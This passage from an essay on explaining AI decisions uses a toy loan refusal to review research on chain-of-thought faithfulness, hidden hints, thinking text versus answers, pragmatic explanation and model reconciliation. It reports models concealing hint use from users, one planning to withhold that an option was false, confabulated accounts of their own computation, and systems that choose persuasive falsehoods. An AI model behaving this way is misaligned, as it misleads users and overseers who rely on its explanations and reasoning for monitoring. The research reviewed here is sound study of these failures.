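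The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model favoured either yes or no across that whole group of questions, and its errors were in the same direction. By this standard, 13.5% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs were unfaithful, compared with 0.37% of DeepSeek-R1's and 0.04% (two pairs) of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's with extended reasoning.

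These rates are much lower than those from hint tests, but they are shares of all question pairs, whereas hint tests count only the cases in which a hint worked. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the results could have another explanation, because reversing a question may change which facts the model recalls. As evidence against that explanation, they could partly detect the lean in the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. They call their evidence preliminary.

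### Does an unmentioned hint matter?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any text leaves out most of a model's computation, so an account may be incomplete and still correct about what it covers. The paper corrupts reasoning that hint tests had marked as unfaithful and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the reasoning helped produce the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

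This is a reasonable defence of the text, but its strength depends on which question the text is supposed to answer. The two runs differ, by design, only in the hint, so on Lipton's account of contrastive explanation, the hint explains why the model gave this answer rather than its earlier one. If the colleague's note turned a refusal into an approval, a text that correctly describes the role of income may help an engineer who wants to know how the model handles income, but it doesn't explain to an auditor why the verdict changed.

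METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a different reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It accepts that not everything in a chain of thought should be taken at face value, but suggests treating the text less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad for tasks that need planning or a memory for intermediate steps. On this view, we should expect many hints to go unmentioned, because copying an answer out of a metadata tag takes no scratch work.

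In its own experiments, METR tested whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and the results suggested that they might. That standard is easier to meet than the one for Ana's letter, which has to give the reasons that decided one particular case. A monitor can work if signs of trouble show up somewhere in the text, even in a form only a specialist would notice.

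If a model uses its chain of thought as a scratchpad, the text should matter most for tasks the model can't do without it. Researchers can test this by editing the text.

### Changing the reasoning text

In Ana's case, a tester could replace "40 + 6 = 46" with "40 + 16 = 56" and let the model continue. If the model uses what it has written, it will subtract 10, get 46 and send her application to review. If it still refuses her, it either detected the error or did not use the line. The tester could also delete everything after "40 + 6 = 46" and ask for the verdict immediately. A refusal would mean that the model had finished the sum without writing it down or had reached the verdict in some other way.

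Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed several tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They mainly used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

1. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. On algebra word problems, having the full reasoning rather than none changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of mostly school-level science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time.
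2. They inserted a mistake and let the model continue. One problem required taking 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was still on the list.
3. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy did not improve over giving no reasoning at all, so the extra computing time that a longer text allows could not explain the benefit of reasoning.
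4. They had a model paraphrase the reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the exact wording did not carry hidden information.

On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model could often answer confidently without writing out its reasoning. They also stress that none of the tests can prove written reasoning faithful, because they had no independent record of the model's actual reasoning. A model that settles on an answer before writing its reasoning may still correctly describe how it reached that answer.

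*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* later questioned whether these tests measure faithfulness at all. It repeated the comparison of model sizes in other model families and found that, after correcting for models' bias toward particular answer options, the measure correlated strongly with accuracy.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, applied a simpler version to newer models, using 100 grade-school maths problems. The model answers once with reasoning and once without, and the reasoning counts as faithful only if the two answers differ. 54% of GPT-5.2's chains of thought counted as faithful, and 27% of Claude Opus 4.5's. When Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one, Claude's rate rose to 89%. Sampling more chains doesn't change how the model writes each one, so a change that large probably reflects a problem with the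 measurement. The rule also gives odd results on easy tasks. If a model can add up Ana's score without writing anything and then writes the sum out correctly, its reasoning counts as unfaithful.

### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied how the role of a model's written reasoning depends on task difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from the error. Some continuations ignored the error, some explicitly corrected it, and some followed it to a wrong answer. The table gives the share that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy on the whole question set in brackets.

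| Model | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning problems (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors in the text did the most damage on the hardest questions. The question sets also differ in other ways, so Jia and Mu looked for closer comparisons. Among the exam questions, which share a format, the proportion of Gemma's continuations that ended in a wrong answer ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a subject called global facts. When the error was a changed number, the proportion was 3.9% for grade-school maths and 64.5% for a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems. In a statistical model of all the Gemma results, task difficulty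 accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation, and the type of error for less than 1%.

Difficulty can't be the only factor, though. Llama solved 55.3% of the grade-school problems and Gemma solved 57.9% of the hard reasoning problems, so the two tasks were about equally difficult for them. Yet Llama followed 12.4% of the errors and Gemma followed 40.9%. DeepSeek's distilled model, which learned from a reasoning model, followed few errors on any of the three sets. The figures for the hard problems are also probably too high. Two people checked a random sample by hand and found that 24% of Gemma's continuations on those problems had followed the error, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The order of the three sets stayed the same in the hand check. All three models are small, and nobody has run this experiment on the largest ones.

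The result fits METR's picture of a scratchpad, but it is a problem for the lender. A decision like Ana's takes only two small sums and a comparison, which a capable model can probably do without writing anything down. The written arithmetic is therefore likely to be a poor guide to what caused the verdict, even if every line is correct. On a difficult application, the text would be more likely to have shaped the verdict, and so would any mistake in it.

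Jia and Mu point out that they tested only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it reflects the computation that produced the text. A model that ignores a corrupted step may have solved the problem internally by the same method it originally wrote down.

Another measure goes a step further and compares the dependence a text displays with the dependence the model shows. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, first work out which earlier steps each step needs as support. In Ana's case, the line "46 − 10 = 36" needs the line "40 + 6 = 46", and the verdict needs the line with 36. They then measure, in terms of information, how strongly each step and the answer depend on what came before. If D₂ is the dependence on the supporting steps and D₁ is the extra dependence on other earlier steps, then

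unfaithful share = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Suppose the model had also written that Ana's form looked careless, and no later line referred to this remark. If the remark still made refusal more likely once the score of 36 was in the text, that effect would count towards D₁. Liu and colleagues found that answers with a larger unfaithful share tended to be more uncertain, but that the share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is faithful. Their measure takes the question as given, so it would miss the effect of the colleague's note on Ana's form, which a hint test can detect.

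### Looking inside the model

The most direct check compares the model's explanation with its internal activity. In 2025, Anthropic published research that traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers, including the answer to 36 + 59. The researchers found two processes running in parallel, one that estimated the total and one that worked out its last digit exactly. The model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it instead described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

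The description would be a good answer for a pupil because it is familiar, easy to follow and gives the right total, but it is a wrong account of what the model did, much like the lender's story to Ana about a required income. Planting a cue or comparing answers would not have revealed the mismatch, because the method described and the method used lead to the same number.

Sometimes the same tracing supports the model's account. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal activity showed that it took the root of 64, as its text indicated. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, which was too hard for it, its text mentioned using a calculator, which it did not have. When the user suggested an answer to a similar problem, the model worked backwards from that answer to find intermediate steps that would lead to it. All three texts looked like ordinary working,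 and only the internal evidence showed which one matched the computation.

Tracing each example takes a lot of expert work, and the diagrams capture only part of what a model computes. A lender could not trace every refusal, but it could trace a few typical ones to check whether the model's usual explanation describes its usual method.

### What reaches the user

Reasoning models produce two texts, the thinking text and the answer that the user sees. A third paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared them in 10,506 cases from the hint experiment in which a model had followed the hint. Young used lists of keywords, such as "professor" and "leaked", to detect mentions of the hint. The hint appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

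One question asked what share of Americans consider it very important for the media to be free of government censorship, and the hint gave an answer from a stolen answer key. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B repeated the hint in its thinking text, concluded that it should answer B, and gave the user only the letter B. DeepSeek-R1 told the user that its answer came from the hint about unauthorized access. Models varied widely in how often the hint appeared in their thinking text but not in their answer. A keyword appeared in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's thinking texts but in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in its thinking text in 19.6% of cases.

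The version for the user omits the reason that made the difference, and in some of the cases this looks like tailoring at the expense of faithfulness. On a medical question, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text gave a reason in favour of option B, but the answer defended the hinted option D with a medical mechanism that appeared nowhere in the thinking text. A reader would find the answer convincing and learn nothing about the hint. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B's thinking text included a plan not to tell the user that the chosen option was false, "to avoid confusion".

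In most of the strongest gaps, the answer is a single letter, so it omits the hint along with every other reason. A bare letter follows the instruction to select exactly one answer, but it isn't an explanation for any audience. The thinking texts were also usually much longer than the answers, and the keywords included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear by chance. About 6.5% of the responses hit a length limit, which may have cut off an acknowledgment of the hint in the answer.

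The comparison does show that a more informative account often existed but did not reach the user. It also shows that the omission is avoidable, since both texts mentioned the hint in a third of the cases. Whoever writes the explanation for Ana should therefore start from the thinking text where it is available, though many commercial models return only a reasoning summary.

The thinking text needs checking too. Young describes it as a second stream of generated text rather than a direct view of the computation, and in more than a tenth of the cases it did not mention the hint either. The experiment also did not vary the audience. To test whether writing for a particular reader causes the omission, researchers would have to ask for an explanation each time and change only the intended reader, keeping the question, the hint and the length of the answer the same.

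## Starting from what the listener already believes

Once the lender knows what produced the refusal, it has to decide which part to tell Ana, and that depends on what she already believes. Suppose she knows the cut-offs and how the model counts income and years at her address, but wrongly believes that a good postcode like hers adds 10 points and that missed payments don't lower her score. She would then think she scored 40 + 6 + 10 = 56 and should have got the loan.

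Ana would learn nothing new from an accurate letter about how the model counts income. She would learn something from a letter that gave the missed payment as the reason for her refusal, though perhaps not what the lender intended. If she thinks she started with 56 points, she can work out that the missed payment must have taken more than 16 points off her score. She would then expect to get the loan without it, when her application would actually go to review. The letter is true, but she reaches a false conclusion because she combines it with a false belief.

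### What a listener learns from "because"

Harding and colleagues, whose formal theory of explanation starts from the conversation, offer a way to calculate what a particular listener will take from a particular answer. To write down what depends on what, they use a structural causal model, which has four parts:

- exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- endogenous variables, whose values the model works out;
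- a function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from other variables;
- a probability distribution over the values of the exogenous variables.

For the toy lender, the endogenous variables could be the three entries on the form, the score and the verdict. The formula is the function for the score, and the cut-offs are the function for the verdict. The exogenous variables stand for whatever in an applicant's life determined the entries. To intervene on a variable, we replace its function with a fixed value and leave everything else alone. Setting Ana's missed payments to 0 is an intervention.

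Harding and colleagues use an example about a tan to illustrate how a listener interprets an explanation. Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. In their causal model, Alice gets a tan if she is in Rome and it is sunny there, or if she goes to a tanning salon. These three yes-or-no facts have eight possible combinations, five of which produce a tan. Being in Rome is a cause of the tan in only two of those five, and it is sunny in Rome in both. Bob can therefore infer that it was sunny, although Alice didn't mention the weather.

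The rule Bob follows here is that of a "literal listener", who drops every situation in which the answer would be false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others:

P(situation | answer) ∝ P(situation) × (1 if the answer is true in that situation, 0 if it is false)

If Bob thought the five combinations were equally likely before, he now gives each of the remaining two a probability of one half. If he had known that it had rained in Rome all week, the same answer would have puzzled him. If he had already known about the trip, he might still be wondering about the tan after hearing the answer.

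### Choosing the most useful answer

Several answers can be true at once, so the theory also needs a rule for choosing among them. Harding and colleagues assume that the listener has a decision to make and that a helpful speaker wants it to go well. The usefulness of an answer is the reward the speaker can expect the listener to get after hearing it:

usefulness = Σ (probability that the listener takes action *a* after the answer) × (actual reward of *a*)

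The speaker subtracts a cost for answers that are long or hard to follow, and favours whichever answer scores highest.

In their example, a house near Bob's has burned down. Bob knows that it had a thatched roof and that there was a drought, but not which of these matters for fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. His own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. Replacing it has a reward of 0, while keeping it has a reward of −1 if thatch can cause fires and +1 if only drought can.

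Suppose a fire needs both. Alice can truthfully blame the thatch or the drought, and each answer rules out one of the four possibilities, so the two are equally informative. But they aren't equally useful. The formulas leave open how reliably Bob picks the action that looks best to him. If we set that parameter to 1, which makes him rather unreliable, he replaces the roof with probability 0.73 after hearing about the thatch and 0.58 after hearing about the drought. Without any explanation, the probability is 0.62. The true answer about the drought leaves him slightly worse off than silence, because the one possibility it rules out is a reason to replace the roof. (A perfectly rational Bob would replace it in all three cases.)

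The best cause to cite can depend on what Bob already knows. Suppose Alice thinks he is just as likely to be deciding whether to move away from the drought area. Citing the drought and citing the thatch are then equally useful. But if Bob already knows that droughts cause fires, the thatch is the better cause to cite.

An influential earlier definition, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, required an explanation to cite something the listener doesn't know. Harding and colleagues think this is too strict. Bob already knew that the roof was thatched, but he learned that the thatch mattered. Ana is in the same position, since she remembers her missed payment.

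An explanation can be useful even if it cites a cause the listener already knows. Bob forgot Charlie's birthday last week and has now arrived late to meet him. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross. Bob knows his lateness is part of the reason, but wonders whether he should also apologize for the birthday. Alice says, "Because you were late." Bob concludes that the birthday had nothing to do with it, since otherwise she would have mentioned it. Harding and colleagues call someone who reasons this way a pragmatic listener, and they judge an explanation by how much it improves such a listener's decisions.

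### When the listener's goal is unknown

The lender may not know what Ana wants to do next. For such cases, Harding and colleagues propose a stand-in decision called the manipulation game. The listener picks one variable to change and scores a point in each possible situation where some change to that variable would reverse the fact in question. Each point is weighted by the probability of the situation.

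Psychologists have found that people tend to cite the unusual cause when an event needs both causes, and the common one when either is enough. The game can explain this pattern. Suppose 80% of summers bring a drought and 10% of houses have thatched roofs. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so the roof scores 0.8, while the drought scores only 0.1. If either is enough, the roof matters only when there is no drought, so it scores 0.2 and the drought scores 0.9. A helpful speaker should therefore cite the roof in the first case and the drought in the second. Listeners can work backwards from the cause someone cites to how the causes combine.

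In the loan model, a high enough income would get any refused applicant approved, but clearing missed payments would not always be enough, because some applicants would still score below 40. A lender who knows nothing about an applicant's plans therefore has a reason to mention income. But the game is a crude guide to what Ana needs. It awards a point for any change that would work, however unrealistic, and it averages over all possible applications instead of using only hers.

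The theory is also limited to answers of the form "because of X", where X is a cause, and her postcode is not a cause of anything in the model. A complete list of true causes might therefore leave it out, and she would not find that odd, because she believes her postcode helped her. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume the listener already knows which variables exist, although explanations are often most useful when they introduce a new one.

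### When a false answer would be more useful

The formula for usefulness doesn't require the answer to be true, and a true answer isn't always the more useful one. It is in this example, because if Alice had falsely blamed the birthday, Bob would have made an unnecessary apology.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated conversations in which telling the truth can conflict with helping the listener choose well. A listener must choose one of three coloured shapes, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The speaker knows all the values but can send only one message about one feature. If circles are worth 1 and the best object on offer is a circle, the message "circles are worth 2" is false but makes a good choice more likely.

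A simulated speaker whose only goal was to give the listener accurate beliefs always told the truth, and its listeners earned an average of 0.54. Another speaker chose messages to increase the listener's reward in the immediate choice. It told the truth only 36% of the time, and its listeners earned an average of 1.28. When the researchers tested the same messages on every other possible set of three objects, that average fell to 0.52, slightly below the average for the truthful speaker's listeners.

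The conflict shrank when the speaker took all nine possible objects into account. It then told the truth 53% of the time, and its listeners earned 0.95 across the different sets. When it always picked the most useful message, instead of just favouring better ones, it told the truth every time and they earned 1.28. But a speaker that aimed only to get the listener to choose the best object was truthful just half the time, even when it always picked the best message for that aim. In these simulations, telling the truth was the best strategy only when the speaker was preparing the listener for many choices rather than pushing a particular one.

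This is a good reason not to judge an explanation by the next thing Ana does. Suppose the lender expects her to reapply too soon and tells her that it refuses everyone with an income under 60 thousand. She may sensibly wait, but she may also wait too long, because 54 thousand would be enough if her other entries stayed the same. If she repeats the rule to a friend who would have qualified with 50 thousand, the friend may never apply.

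People don't treat truth as an absolute rule in conversation either. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues treat truthfulness as a matter of the listener's beliefs, and relevance as a matter of how well the listener's actions turn out. Leaving aside the cost of speaking, they combine the two as

overall utility = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × truthfulness

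where λ is between 0 (only truth counts) and 1 (only relevance counts). When the two conflicted, participants traded one off against the other. According to Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation for a code version of this model, the best-fitting λ was 0.55 for participants who chose freely among thirty statements about mushrooms without being nudged towards either goal.

In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) gave the mushroom task to seven language models, each playing a tour guide who advises a tourist on which of three mushrooms to pick. Training on human feedback improved both honesty and helpfulness in the two models that the researchers could test before and after it. Prompting models to reason before they answered made them more helpful but often less honest, and a much larger share of their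 false statements were helpful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful and usually helpful, so the task didn't force models to choose between the two. These models are old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current ones sacrifice honesty for helpfulness.

A lender's interests also differ from Ana's. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and Amiri-Margavi, 2026) tested language models as advisers whose payoffs conflicted with those of the people they advised. The models' advice conveyed nearly all the information they had but exaggerated it upwards, and the exaggeration grew with the conflict. The results were almost the same whether the instructions emphasized honesty or maximizing the payoff.

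An intermediate λ may be reasonable for a friend giving directions, but it would be a poor rule for explaining a model, because a large enough gain in usefulness could outweigh any falsehood. The lender can avoid this by discarding false answers before ranking the rest. It can still tailor the explanation to Ana, but only by choosing among statements that are true of the model.

### The smallest set of corrections

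Researchers in AI planning, who build systems that work out sequences of actions, developed a method that applies this restriction. A planner's user may find a good plan strange because the user has a different picture of the task. In *model reconciliation*, the system compares its own model with its estimate of the user's and looks for corrections that would make the plan look right to the user. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes this from the case in which a user has the right model but can't follow the reasoning. If Ana knew the formula but had added wrongly, she would need help with the sum.

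In the loan example, the method starts from what Ana already believes and searches for the smallest set of true corrections that would lead her to expect a refusal.

| What the lender corrects | Score Ana then expects | Verdict Ana then expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 + 6 + 10 = 56 | Approval |
| A postcode adds nothing | 40 + 6 = 46 | Review |
| A missed payment costs 10 | 40 + 6 + 10 − 10 = 46 | Review |
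| Both | 40 + 6 − 10 = 36 | Refusal |

Neither correction is enough alone, because each leaves Ana expecting a review. If she had asked only why she didn't get the loan, either would be enough, since 46 is below the cut-off of 50. The size of the smallest explanation therefore depends on her foil (the alternative outcome she asks about) as well as her beliefs. Several explanations can also tie for smallest. Chakraborti and colleagues note that users may value these differently even when they are equivalent in theory, and the method doesn't determine which one to give. For Ana, the correction about missed payments seems more useful, because she can make her next payment on time more easily than she can change her postcode.

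*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) describes four kinds of explanation. Suppose Ana has a third false belief, that years at an address stop counting after ten. This mistake doesn't matter for her own score, because she has lived at her address for only three years.

- A *model patch* corrects every difference between the two models, so it would include the ten-year limit.
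- A *plan patch* corrects only the differences that concern actions in the plan. It shows that the plan would work, but not necessarily that it is the best one.
- A *minimally complete* explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the system's plan the best one in the user's updated model. In Ana's case, that means the two corrections in the last row of the table.
- A *minimally monotonic* explanation is the smallest one that stays valid whatever the system explains later.

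The last kind exists because a correction can make an earlier decision look wrong. Ana's uncle Felix, for example, has an income of 24 thousand, 15 years at his address, a good postcode and no missed payments. The lender approves him with a score of 24 + 30 = 54. This doesn't surprise Ana, who also gets 54 because she counts only ten of his years but adds 10 points for the postcode. After the lender explains her own refusal, she drops the postcode points and gets 44 for Felix, so his approval now looks like a mistake to her. Her two errors had cancelled out until the lender corrected one of them. If the lender expects Ana to think about other people's applications, it should mention the ten-year error too.

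### Do people explain and understand this way?

The 2018 paper also tested these explanations on people, using a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A robot and its human commander have different maps of a building, because rubble has blocked some routes and opened others. In one study, participants played the robot and marked corrections on the commander's map. The 12 participants with no limit on length mostly gave all the differences. Another 10 were told to use as little information as they felt necessary, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

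In the other study, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged the plan correctly, and most participants said the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. The results compare types of explanation with one another, not with having no explanation. Every correction was true, so the study didn't test whether participants would notice a false one.

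A robot can also avoid surprising people by doing what they expect. In the study, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. The plans that the commander expected needed no corrections, but they cost 16. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction. The lender could do something similar by approving Ana because she expected it, but that would change the decision rather than the explanation. If the lender did this secretly, its letter would match her beliefs, but its model would no longer follow its own formula.

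The method is harder to apply to a neural network. A planner has an explicit model of its task, and the study also assumed that the commander's map was known exactly. Nobody can read the equivalent of the robot's map directly from a language model, so even a correction as simple as "postcodes add nothing" would need experimental evidence.

### How reconciliation can produce lies

Telling Ana "We refuse all incomes under 60 thousand" would also have made her expect a refusal. This statement is false, since Ben got his loan with an income of 42 thousand. But the shortest true explanation needs two corrections and this is only one statement, so a search for the shortest message that removes her surprise would choose it. Only the requirement that every correction be true of the system prevents this.

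The original work on model reconciliation included that requirement. In 2019, Chakraborti and Kambhampati showed that a designer can relax it so that the same procedure generates false explanations. In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues describe how false explanations can also arise less deliberately. Some later systems don't represent the user's beliefs, but learn to predict which information will make a decision seem understandable to people. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that explanations chosen this way may satisfy users without being true.

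This route is more worrying than the other because nobody has to intend a lie. Rewarding a system when people stop asking questions encourages it to produce the statement about incomes under 60 thousand, even if everyone who built it wanted it to be honest.

### Finding out what the listener believes

All of this assumes that the lender knows what Ana believes. If it wrongly assumes she knows how much a missed payment lowers her score, it will correct only her mistake about the postcode, and she will wonder why nobody reviewed her application. The lender could avoid this by asking her. For example, a chatbot could have Ana work out her own score before it explains anything, and her sum of 40 + 6 + 10 would reveal both errors.

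In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model help people understand it over a conversation of several turns. The model would learn what the user knows and use that to improve the user's understanding of the model. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internals. They also hope that models could teach people concepts that humans don't yet have.

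They concede that the approach may trade completeness for interaction, and that it is less suited to high-stakes safety work when the model might be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate because the user's responses are part of the method, so a good result may depend as much on the user as on the model.

Knowing Ana well also doesn't help a language model report its own computation. A detailed profile of the user would not have corrected Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong account of how it did addition, and might only have made that account easier to follow. Such a profile could also help a system pick whichever reasons are most likely to persuade Ana.

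Many systems use a much cruder profile, such as the user's level of education. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with *ELI-Why*, a set of about 13,400 "why" questions. They had GPT-4 write explanations for readers at elementary, high school and graduate level, and asked people to judge which level each explanation suited. The explanations matched their intended level only 50% of the time, compared with 79% for explanations laypeople put together. When participants judged explanations against their own needs, they rated GPT-4's as 20% less suitable on average than the laypeople's.

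GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may match a reading level more reliably. The questions were about the world, not a model's own outputs, so the results concern how well explanations fit their readers rather than whether they are faithful to a model's computation. But even if the lender had matched its explanation perfectly to Ana's education, it would not have learned that she thought her postcode counted. Someone with the same degree might know that postcodes don't count but be mistaken about something else.

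## Deciding what to leave out

ResNet, a widely used image classifier, performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label a single picture. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, point out that revealing all of a neural network's operations and parameters would give a complete explanation of it. Nobody could follow such an explanation, though. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about its formal definition, under which any circuit in a network counts as an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful".

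A usable explanation omits nearly all of the model's computation. The lender can start by leaving out what Ana already knows, but it still has to decide how much of the rest she needs.

### Filtering by complexity and importance

One of the first programs to decide what to leave out for each user grew out of the work on MYCIN. MYCIN usually explained a conclusion by citing a single rule, which was accurate but incomplete. Doctors had to ask for all the rules to see the overall reasoning. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, a chapter by Wallis and Shortliffe based on a 1982 paper, describes the newer program, a prototype that could shorten a whole chain of reasoning to suit the person asking.

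Whoever built the knowledge base scored each concept's complexity and importance. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program included concepts whose complexity lay between the user's expertise and a limit two points higher. A request for more detail raised that limit by another two points. The program always included the two ends of the chain, as well as any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise, regardless of its complexity.

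The table shows how this worked for a question about how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones.

| Step in the chain | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid gland | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| More cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | | | |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | | | Shown |
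| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | | Shown | Shown |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | | Shown | Shown |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | | | |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Shown | Shown | Shown |

A user with an expertise rating of 6 would normally not hear about calcium in the blood, which had a complexity rating of only 3. The program mentioned it anyway because its importance rating was 8.

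When the program skipped a step, it joined the steps on either side. If the gland raises blood calcium by way of bone breakdown, "the gland raises blood calcium" is still correct. Other omissions in the same example are riskier. The program stored a certainty for every link, and one link in this chain had a certainty of only 0.5, where 1 means certain. The sample answers state every link as a plain fact, so a doctor who went on to ask whether a particular patient would get stones might expect them too confidently. (The program did mention uncertainty when it reasoned backwards from an effect to its cause.)

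Wallis and Shortliffe also admit that they simplified the chain for illustration. Parathyroid hormone makes the kidneys retain calcium, which works against the rise in urinary calcium. Their program's chain left out this effect, so the explanation was faithful to the program but incomplete about the body. If the program had used both effects and shown only one, the explanation would have misled people about the program too.

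Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, propose a similar filter for robots and self-driving cars, though they have not implemented it. They would use the system's own design model to extract a record of which events cause which actions, then hide whatever a given type of listener doesn't need. In one example, an engineer wants to know why a factory robot speeds up or slows down, so the filter hides the robot's reasons for turning left or right. This is harmless if turning doesn't affect speed. But if the robot slows down in order to turn, hiding the reason for the turn also hides from the engineer part of the reason it slowed down.

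A complexity score can't detect this problem, because it describes one concept at a time. To tell whether an omission is safe, we have to check what the shortened explanation implies about the system.

### When a simpler model is exact

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed a theory that provides such a check. It treats the explanation as a second, simpler model and compares it with the full one:

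1. State which parts of the full model correspond to each part of the simpler model.
2. Intervene on the full model, run it, and translate the result into the simpler model's terms.
3. Make the matching intervention on the simpler model and run that.
4. Compare the two results. If they agree for every intervention that has a match, the simpler model is exact.

If τ translates results and ω translates interventions, the requirement for every such intervention *i* is

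τ(result of the full model after *i*) = result of the simpler model after ω(*i*)

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe this as the two models agreeing on what happens and on what would happen if something were different.

Suppose the lender merges income and years at address into one quantity called "stability", equal to income in thousands + 2 × years. The simpler model is then

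score = stability − 10 × missed payments

Ana's stability is 40 + 6 = 46. The table compares the two models for several changes to her application.

| Ana's application | Full model | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| As she submitted it | 40 + 6 − 10 = 36, refusal | 46 − 10 = 36, refusal |
| Income of 50 thousand | 50 + 6 − 10 = 46, review | 56 − 10 = 46, review |
| 10 years at her address | 40 + 20 − 10 = 50, approval | 60 − 10 = 50, approval |
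| No missed payment | 40 + 6 = 46, review | 46 − 0 = 46, review |

They agree for every other applicant too, because the full model uses income and years only through this sum. Anyone with a stability of 60 and one missed payment scores 50, whether they earn 60 thousand and have just moved in or earn 40 thousand and have lived there for ten years.

Most ways of merging the two entries would fail. If the lender just added income and years, Ana would get 43, and so would someone with an income of 33 thousand and 10 years at their address. With one missed payment, that person's actual score is 33 + 20 − 10 = 43, which sends them to review, but the lender refused Ana. No rule based on the unweighted sum can give both verdicts.

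In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to describe any simplification of this kind. The first drops a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects, as Wallis and Shortliffe's program did with bone breakdown. The second merges several variables, and the third merges several values of one variable. "Stability" merges two variables, then merges all combinations of their values that have the same total. The operations don't guarantee an exact result, so each simplification still needs checking.

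Merging values can even make an explanation less misleading. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. Likewise, telling Ana that the lender refused her because she scored 36 could suggest that 37 would have been enough. Telling her that it was because she scored below 40 gives less detail but a better idea of what would have changed the decision.

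A simpler model can be exact and still be unhelpful. If the lender tells Ana that her stability is 46 but not how it arrived at that number, she can't work out what a pay rise would do. Exactness ensures correct answers to the questions the simpler model covers, but those may not include hers.

### Checking a simplification of a neural network

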